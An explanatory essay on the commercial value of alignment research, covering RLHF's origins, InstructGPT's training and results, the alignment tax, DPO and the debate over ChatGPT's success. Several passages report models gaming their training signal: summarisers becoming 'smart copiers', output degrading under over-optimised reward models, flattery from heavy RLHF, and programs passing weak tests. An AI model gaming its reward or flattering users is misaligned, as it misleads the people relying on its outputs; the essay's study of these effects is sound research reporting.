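# The commercial payoff of alignment research and the case it makes for public funding

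## What does it mean to say that alignment research pays?

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Much of the field grew out of worry that future machines might be powerful and hard to control, but some of its methods have also proved useful to companies selling AI products. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a learned model of human preferences. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text-predicting program into ChatGPT, a chatbot that the public could use, and the other large developers adopted the method too.

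This history has suggested an argument for public funding. If alignment research earns a commercial return, then a government that funds it is making an investment as well as taking a precaution. Whether the argument works depends partly on what "alignment" covers, but more on who collects the return and whether the profitable work is also the work that would prevent a disaster.

### Alignment, safety and capability

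Capability is what a system can do, such as solve hard mathematical problems or write long programs. Safety is freedom from harm, whatever its source. A system can cause harm by doing something nobody asked for or by doing exactly what a criminal asked for. Alignment is the match between a system's behaviour and somebody's intentions. A model can therefore be capable but badly aligned, for example if it could write a program but produces rambling text instead. It can also match its user's wishes perfectly and be unsafe, for example if the user wants help with a bank robbery.

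One piece of work often affects alignment, capability and safety at once. A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Training it to answer brings its behaviour closer to what the user wanted, which is alignment. The same training lets people reach knowledge the model had already absorbed, which looks from the outside like a gain in capability. If the training also rewards polite refusals of criminal requests, safety improves as well.

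Researchers disagree about what counts as alignment research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out several concepts of alignment. On the simplest, an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so aligning a system means making it better at carrying out tasks. It is then almost automatically true that alignment research improves products, but this tells us very little about systems more powerful than today's. A wider definition leaves open whether alignment research improves products.

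The purpose of a technique can change while the technique stays the same. The RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* describes "character training", which shapes the manner of a model's replies rather than their content. The AI company Anthropic added it to its Claude 3 models. According to the book, developers now seem to value RLHF more as a performance tool than as a safety one.

### How the work could earn money

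Alignment research pays most directly by making the product better. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, an early model, to follow instructions. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, reported in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post available by January 2023, that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

Alignment work can also lower the cost of errors and misuse. An insurer that puts a chatbot on its website has to pay people to catch its hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and may have to honour a wrong price quote. A model that hallucinates less saves the insurer money even if its answers are no better written.

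Alignment research can also pay by earning buyers' trust. A hospital choosing between two models of similar quality cannot test for every failure that matters to it, so it may choose the seller with a reputation for being more careful. This return depends on buyers' beliefs about the seller, which may be wrong.

### The funding argument, taken apart

Stated in full, the case for public money contains four claims:

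1. The technique improves the product.
2. Customers pay for the improvement.
3. Private firms would not do enough of the work unaided.
4. The work that pays also lowers severe risks.

The claim about private firms relies on a distinction from the economics of research. The private return is the gain to the organisation that paid for the work, and spillover is the gain to others, at home or abroad, who did not pay. Firms decide how much research to do based on their private return, so when spillover is large they tend to do less than would be good for everyone.

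Alignment research produces spillover. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described Anthropic's early work on RLHF. The team published both the method and a large set of human judgements about which answers were more helpful, and competitors could use both. The team had also drawn on preference data released by other researchers. In a discussion of alignment data as a public good, Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build a high-quality dataset of this kind.

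The four claims are separate, though easy to confuse. Suppose a new training method makes chatbots much better and every competitor copies it within a year. Prices fall, users enjoy the improvement, and no seller earns more than before. The firms have to do the work anyway to stay in the market, so there is no gap for a government to fill. The example also has no bearing on catastrophe.

Customers can pay even when the technique has done nothing, perhaps for a reputation or for accuracy that came from a larger model and cleaner data. Firms can also neglect research that improves no product and that no customer has asked for, such as a study of how to supervise systems far more capable than any on sale. That research might not lower any risk either. The link to severe risk can also hold without the other claims. If RLHF had failed commercially, it might still have been a step towards controlling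 much stronger systems, though the fourth claim would then need rewording, since the work would not have paid.

The claims are also in some tension. The more customers pay for alignment work, the more reason firms have to fund it themselves, and the more likely it is that a public grant funds research that would have happened anyway. Evidence of a large commercial return therefore supports the first two claims but, taken alone, weakens the third. Large spillovers would offset this. So would a gap between the alignment work that sells and the alignment work that matters most for severe risks, but that gap would weaken the fourth claim.

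Commercial evidence can do the least to support the fourth claim. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had essentially studied how their models behave on average, and that eliminating bad behaviour in the worst case was still to be done. They worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface". Severe risks come mostly from rare cases, so a product that sells very well on its average behaviour may still pose them.

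*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post by advocates of commercially useful alignment work, drew an objection from a reader. The reader distinguished how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average from how much harder it is to build a safe transformative system than a dangerous one. On this view, alignment work could make AI more useful even if the safe system remained harder to build. The post's defenders agreed but said they hoped for techniques strong enough to change both.

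### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. The tax is negative when alignment improves the product.

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. *Aligning adds time*, by the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of success, while the other cuts every corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argued that strong demands for safety, or for reliability in untested conditions, usually add at least that much time to engineering projects. One of his examples was NASA,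 which wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, gave on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the notion to Yudkowsky and used the phrase for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent. According to the EA Forum entry, he saw two responses: persuade people to pay the tax, or do research that reduces it.

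Leike later split the alignment tax into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of quality against an unaligned baseline. He proposed measuring it by the extra computing needed to regain that quality, so a model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax. A development tax is the cost of researchers, computing and human raters. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The third part is delay, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

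Leike cared because of competition. Customers can switch model suppliers very easily, so he thought that even a 10% performance tax might lose a seller many of its customers in the long run. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* adds that before a launch, the danger that a faster rival will release first looms larger than a harm that may never happen.

By then Anthropic had measured the alignment tax in its own models twice. The results are old and come from models far weaker than any the large developers sell today, but they changed how people thought about the question.

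The earlier test used a prompt instead of RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They gave models a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and compared scores with and without it. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest (13 billion and 52 billion parameters) noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Askell and colleagues called the alignment tax on large models small, but warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

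Bai and colleagues tested the stronger intervention, RLHF, the following year. Paid workers chatted with models and chose the better of two replies. A preference model learned from those choices, and RLHF used its scores as the reward. The team then averaged results over seven benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense and language. When the prompt had no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of the small models, which the paper called severe alignment taxes, and raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The effect changed from harmful to helpful at roughly 10 billion parameters. When the prompt included worked examples, the large models did about as well as they had before RLHF.

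The team cautioned that the workers had chatted mainly with the 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better than small ones.

The two papers showed that alignment methods of that period did not have to make a large model worse at standard tests. This result doesn't bear on Yudkowsky's proposition, because he was comparing the time needed to build two kinds of superintelligence and Anthropic was comparing benchmark scores. The papers also don't show how much of the gain came from alignment in any sense that matters for severe risk.

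The alignment tax depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's assistant was clearly better than a base model. But raters judging helpfulness alone preferred a model that the same team had trained only to be helpful, although that model was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Harmlessness training therefore carried a positive tax, even though the training as a whole carried a negative one. The assistant might sell well, but its sales would be little evidence that customers wanted the harmlessness training.

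### Why credit is hard to assign

A successful product has many causes, and a sales figure cannot be divided among them. ChatGPT combined RLHF with a simple chat window, free access and a stronger underlying model than most of the public had ever tried. Even when researchers can hold everything else fixed, how much credit RLHF deserves depends on what it is compared with. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF modestly improved their large coding models on a programming test, although the human feedback contained almost no code. But a base coding model given a prompt with a couple of code examples did slightly better, so RLHF deserves credit on that test only when compared with using the base model without those examples.

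Whether a heavily aligned product does better or worse than its rivals, it is hard to tell how much alignment contributed. Leike pointed out that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. He added that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways.

The other difficulty is that most of the sources have a commercial interest in the answer. Leike was working for OpenAI when he described what its customers preferred, and he gave no sales figures. Anthropic ran the tests that found performance gains from RLHF, concluded that there was "little reason" to deploy models without alignment training, and went on to sell models trained in that way. These interests don't make the findings false, and both companies reported results that weakened their case. Anthropic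 found that RLHF made small models perform worse, and OpenAI found that InstructGPT's first version did worse on some question-answering and translation tests. But preference ratings by paid workers don't measure sales, and only the companies have the records that would settle the matter, such as why customers signed, what they paid extra for and why they left.

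## How did training on human feedback make language models usable?

### What a base model does with a request

A base model treats a request as text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT as the default for customers, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published example, GPT-3 responded with four more requests, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the request were text on a random web page.

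Customers could get GPT-3 to do a task by writing text that the answer would naturally continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, gives examples of how people phrased requests for each model. A GPT-3 customer who wanted a simple summary might write that a second-grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and end with the words a parent would use to introduce an easier version, so that the easier version was the most likely text to come next. An InstructGPT customer could just ask for a summary that a second-grader would understand.

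GPT-3 often had the abilities users wanted before it was trained on human feedback. When researchers asked it what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, but on other attempts it answered the same question about half the time. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users had struggled to draw out.

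### From backflips to summaries

The training method came out of work on video games and simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the formula for that reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind pointed out that nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and that a robot trained on a rough formula may maximise it without doing what people wanted. They said that this difficulty lay behind recent worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, and that finding a way to communicate what people actually want would be a significant step towards addressing those worries.

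Their solution was to learn the reward from comparisons. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot's controller trained to score well on the predictions. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, though results on seven Atari games were more mixed.

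People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did, which made the method affordable. For an Atari game, the team estimated a cost of about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Their stated aim was to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks", and they argued that language was key because people express complicated values in words. Five thousand comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

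Summaries went less well. The models learned what the labellers (the people paid to make the comparisons) rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers had in mind. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by humans. The researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

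Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working much more closely with the labellers. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them, which rose to 77% on choices between two summaries. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the feedback-trained model's advantage came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after the team corrected for length.

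Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. They expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be subtler and more dangerous than a false statement in a summary, which is easy to spot and does little damage. They also found a problem that matters for both safety and sales. As they trained models harder to score well with an early reward model, the summaries improved for a while and then got worse. Eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least.

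All three papers state a safety purpose, so RLHF did begin largely as safety work, but the idea of learning from human judgements was older. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on it, used a formula from 1952 to turn comparisons into scores, and described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to modern reinforcement learning. Other groups had used human ratings to train dialogue and translation systems, and one published a similar method for summaries at about the same time as Ziegler's team. Without the safety researchers, somebody else would probably have tried RLHF on large language models, but it is hard to say how much later.

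### The three stages

In a project of OpenAI's alignment team, Ouyang and colleagues applied the procedure used for summaries to whatever customers asked for. The procedure has three stages.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to predict those answers, so it learned to imitate a helpful writer. But as Stiennon and colleagues noted, this kind of training doesn't distinguish between an important error, such as a made-up fact, and a trivial one, such as choosing a different synonym. It also requires people who can write a good answer, and for many tasks it is much easier to recognise one.

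**The reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so a single task produces a lot of data. The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a number, r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is natural.

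Suppose the reward model scores one reply 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first reply. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller picks the other reply, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

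A reward model can't be much more consistent than the people it learns from. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers who had trained them, and 70% accurate for labellers whose data they had not seen.

**Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model now writes replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This stage needs no new human judgements. For a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

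r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned model gave it. The second term penalizes the model in training for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02.

For example, reinforcement learning might make each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token reply twice as likely, on average, as it was under the fine-tuned model. The whole reply is then 2^100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that is about 69, and multiplying it by 0.02 gives a penalty of about 1.4. If the change raised the reward model's score from 0.2 to 1.2, the gain of 1 would not make up for the penalty.

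The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of text that labellers compared. It may give high scores to nonsense that is very different from that text, and training will then push the language model to produce it. This happened when Stiennon and colleagues optimized too strongly against their reward model.

### What the InstructGPT study found

The team trained InstructGPT in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was as big as the largest GPT-3.

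Most of the prompts in the second and third stages came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, where a notice told them that the company might train on what they wrote. The team left out data from customers' live products, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used for training. Writing new text and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, while answering questions and sorting text into categories, the usual tasks in academic tests, made up about 18%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

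In the best-known result, labellers preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This ranking comes from comparing each model's replies with those of a common baseline, a large model that had been through only the supervised stage of training. The small InstructGPT did better against this baseline than GPT-3 did. In a direct comparison at equal size, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples.

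GPT-3 alone ranked lowest. GPT-3 with the good prompt ranked higher, the supervised model higher still, and the models also trained with reinforcement learning highest. A good part of the improvement therefore came from prompting and from imitating human answers, before the reward model was used.

Two checks make the preference result more convincing. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The team also worried that test prompts customers had written for InstructGPT were unfair to GPT-3, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

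Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers thought this was because academic datasets contain mostly tasks that a computer can mark, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. OpenAI knew what customers wanted because it had their prompts. A university team with the same algorithm but no customers would have found this harder to learn, which matters for any plan to fund such work publicly.

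#### Made-up content

On tasks where the reply should use only the information supplied, such as summarising a document, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. This is probably the most commercially useful result in the paper, because customers often want a model to work from their own documents.

Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues reported in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their detailed results, they called the gains "small but significant" and noted that the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers had therefore preferred the model in the headline result even though it was no more truthful on this test.

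#### Benchmark losses

The first version of the training made the model score lower than GPT-3 on standard academic tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss of performance an "alignment tax" and wanted to remove it.

Increasing the drift penalty didn't work. It lowered the reward score considerably, and performance on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. What did work was to mix ordinary text prediction back into the third stage. For every reply that the model practised on, it also trained on eight passages from the data used to build GPT-3. This adds a term to the objective:

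γ · log π(passage)

with γ, the weight on the term, set at 27.8. The change reduced the losses on all the tests without making labellers like the model less. It even took InstructGPT past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though the model still lagged on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

#### Cost

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. These figures leave out failed experiments, researchers' time and labellers' pay, which helps explain why Leike's estimate of the full development cost was higher.

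From this the team concluded that, for the kinds of task their customers brought, spending more on aligning existing models was at the time a better investment than training larger ones. The result is strong early evidence that an alignment technique can improve a product cheaply. But a small model that answers politely still knows much less than a large one. OpenAI also said that the models it sold used the same human feedback as those in the study but a slightly different training method.

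#### What didn't improve

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes. When the researchers told it to be respectful, its measured bias went up.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as many without that instruction, and far more when asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues thought their models' greatest limitation might be that they usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. The team had asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it cared about those most.

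InstructGPT still made some odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there were too many factors to be sure before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

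The study also left out the hardest safety problem, which is aligning systems smarter than people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that improving current systems gave them quick feedback on what works but didn't confront the problems that arise only with smarter-than-human systems. They noted that several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a building block. This is an argument for the method's long-term value, but the experiment didn't test it.

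### Whose preferences?

The human feedback came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. A screening test checked whether candidates could recognise sensitive content, whether they ranked replies as the researchers did, and how well they answered delicate questions. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases, so the data rarely showed where people would have disagreed.

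Researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so the result reflected the researchers' views as well as the labellers' preferences.

Customers also influenced the training, because they wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, people could use OpenAI's models only by joining a waiting list, and the first names on that list came from OpenAI's employees. The people who wrote the prompts weren't always the people who would read the replies. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer that wants users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what the users want. The labellers couldn't see where a reply would be used.

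The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't aligned the model to human values in general. They had shown that the technique could align a model to a particular group of people for a particular purpose. This is enough to make a good product for customers who resemble that group, but a government would need to know much more before treating the same data as a public good.

### Training after InstructGPT

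Developers now use "post-training" for everything they do to a model after the initial training on text. InstructGPT's three stages are still recognisable in it, but by 2025 and 2026 developers had cheaper or more precise substitutes for several parts.

One substitute is AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons instead of a person. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for this. The judging model reads a conversation and two possible replies, decides which better fits a given principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives", and responds only with A or B. The reward model then learns from these answers as it would from a labeller's. This is much cheaper than paying people, but the new model can pick up the judging model's blind spots.

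Anthropic uses a version of this to train the character of its Claude models. The RLHF Book quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on it, as saying that Claude generates questions relevant to a trait such as curiosity, writes several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they show the trait. She said the process uses no human data. People still choose the traits, and Anthropic's researchers closely check how each one changes the model's behaviour.

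Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the preference data and drops the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes it as one of several methods that train on preferences without first learning a reward function. The mathematics follows from the objective above. For any one prompt, the best possible policy under that objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives

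r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every reply to that prompt. Putting this expression into the reward-model loss makes the constant cancel, since only differences in score matter, and what remains is a loss written entirely in the model's own probabilities:

−log σ( β · log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

A developer can minimise this with ordinary training on stored comparisons, without reinforcement learning or a second model. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, replaces the comparisons with good-or-bad ratings of single replies, the kind of information a thumbs-up button collects.

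Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards departs further from training on human feedback. The reward comes from checking whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. This removes both the labellers and the reward model, although an incorrect program can still pass weak tests. It also relies on somebody being able to write down what counts as success, a requirement Christiano and colleagues were trying to get beyond. Improvements in maths or coding from this kind of training owe little to research on human preferences, so they shouldn't automatically count towards the commercial return on alignment research.

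RLHF is still used for tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence or an explanation that suits a nervous beginner. For these, the training signal has to come from a person's judgement of which reply is better, or from a model's imitation of that judgement. A chapter summary for Manning's book on RLHF lists the method as one component of post-training, alongside instruction fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. According to the summary, RLHF mainly changes the style, tone and format of replies and makes them warmer and more helpful, though it also raises some benchmark scores. Developers who push it too far get long, chatty answers, weaker performance elsewhere and sometimes flattery.

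## How much of ChatGPT's success is owed to alignment research?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web at the end of November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that, by some estimates, it had 100 million users in January, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever. OpenAI had been selling access to language models since 2020 without comparable success, but ChatGPT differed from those earlier products in several ways. It ran on a stronger underlying model than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it to converse by imitating dialogues that people wrote, and had then applied RLHF. It was also free and came in a simple chat window. Because these changes arrived together, it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to any one of them.

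Alignment researchers can take credit for ChatGPT's reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and arguably for some of its dialogue training. The chat interface did not require alignment research.

### What its builders thought they had made

MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* draws on interviews with four people who worked on the chatbot: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jan Leike, then head of its alignment team; Sandhini Agarwal; and Liam Fedus. Fedus said that OpenAI hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". The company saw the launch largely as a chance to collect public feedback and use it to fix the system's flaws. Companies don't often play down their own breakthroughs, which makes Fedus's remark somewhat credible, although a modest launch also protects a company if the product disappoints.

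Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. He gave a longer account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024), starting with the instruction-following models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. According to TwinMind's summary of the interview, he also mentioned Google's earlier chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, which were more specialised for chat but which people used for fun rather than for tasks such as reorganising code. On this account, ChatGPT combined two existing kinds of model, one that follows instructions and one that can hold a conversation.

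According to KubeDojo's *The Alignment Problem*, InstructGPT became the default model in OpenAI's API, the service software developers use to send requests to its models, on 27 January 2022. ChatGPT followed ten months later. The models released in between make it easier to see when each ingredient of ChatGPT was introduced.

| Model | Available | Underlying model | Training on how to respond | How people reached it |
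|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | GPT-3 | None | API and a test page |
| InstructGPT | Default from January 2022 | GPT-3 | Written examples and human ratings | API and a test page |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of written examples and of highly rated replies | API and a test page |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with a reward model | API and a test page |
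| ChatGPT | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Dialogues, then RLHF | Free chat window |

By the spring of 2022, anyone with an OpenAI account could use a strong model that followed instructions and had learned from human ratings. Developers used it, but the general public didn't notice. So a better model and human feedback weren't enough to attract a mass audience, though they may have been necessary. A free chat window onto the original GPT-3 would have answered many questions with more questions, and most visitors would probably not have come back.

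### The dispute over Christiano's post

The most detailed argument about credit took place in January and February 2023, under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a post by Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano (2023) was answering people in the AI safety community who thought his work had done harm by making AI more profitable. He replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers had other crude but workable ways to fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought it even more certain that somebody would have developed it by then anyway.

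Soon after ChatGPT became a success, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attributed most of that success to RLHF, which he saw as about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had caused something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano and Habryka had incentives opposite to those of most people who discuss the commercial value of alignment research, and neither was trying to win a grant. Christiano was defending his own work against a charge of recklessness, so a small payoff suited him. Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, so a large payoff would have proved him right.

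Habryka's starting point was wrong as he stated it, because ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were built on GPT-3.5, which was considerably more capable than GPT-3. Christiano pointed this out and listed the differences he thought were more important. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, whereas earlier models were meant for developers. ChatGPT was also much easier to access. And most people hadn't realised how good GPT-3 was, or how much language models had improved since, so they were astonished when they tried one. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good dialogues.

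Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that most of the excitement came from a free and convenient chat window. She guessed that a journalist or investor would have found a version made with imitation and clever prompting about as impressive. Matthew Barnett disagreed. He had tried several times to get an interesting dialogue out of text-davinci-002 and had run some small Turing tests with it, all with poor results. On the day ChatGPT came out, he quickly found it much better at conversation, though he admitted that he might have been prompting the older model badly.

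### What comparing text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 can show

Comparing these two models seems like a way to settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Both are built on GPT-3.5, and the main known difference is the last stage of training. OpenAI trained the earlier model to imitate written examples and the replies that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained the later one, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. If RLHF were the main reason for ChatGPT's success, text-davinci-003 should have been far better than the earlier model.

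Most people who compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning found that RLHF wasn't much better. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested "real but modest effects". One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year, said that quality improved most between the base model and text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and that later gains were much less clear. The InstructGPT study had found a similar pattern.

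The comparison leaves out most of the value of collecting human judgements, though, because text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate replies chosen using human ratings. Some commenters called that a form of reinforcement learning, and others said it was closer to imitation because it doesn't teach a model to aim for better replies than the best ones it has already produced. Either way, the comparison tests the value of one algorithm, and an estimate of alignment research's contribution should also count the human judgements.

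OpenAI had also said that it generally trained each model on the best data available, so models made with the same method might have learned from different data. A gain in text-davinci-003 could come from the different data or from some other improvement, and a loss from one change could hide a gain from another.

A more serious weakness is that the tests measured typical answers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, observed that a small difference in accuracy on benign questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when users try to make it misbehave. Another commenter, who called the guess uninformed, suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly and yet be much better at preventing bad ones. Preventing bad answers could determine whether a large company worried about its reputation launches at all. One objection was that this depends on the use, since someone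 who asks for five drafts and picks the best doesn't much care how bad the worst one is.

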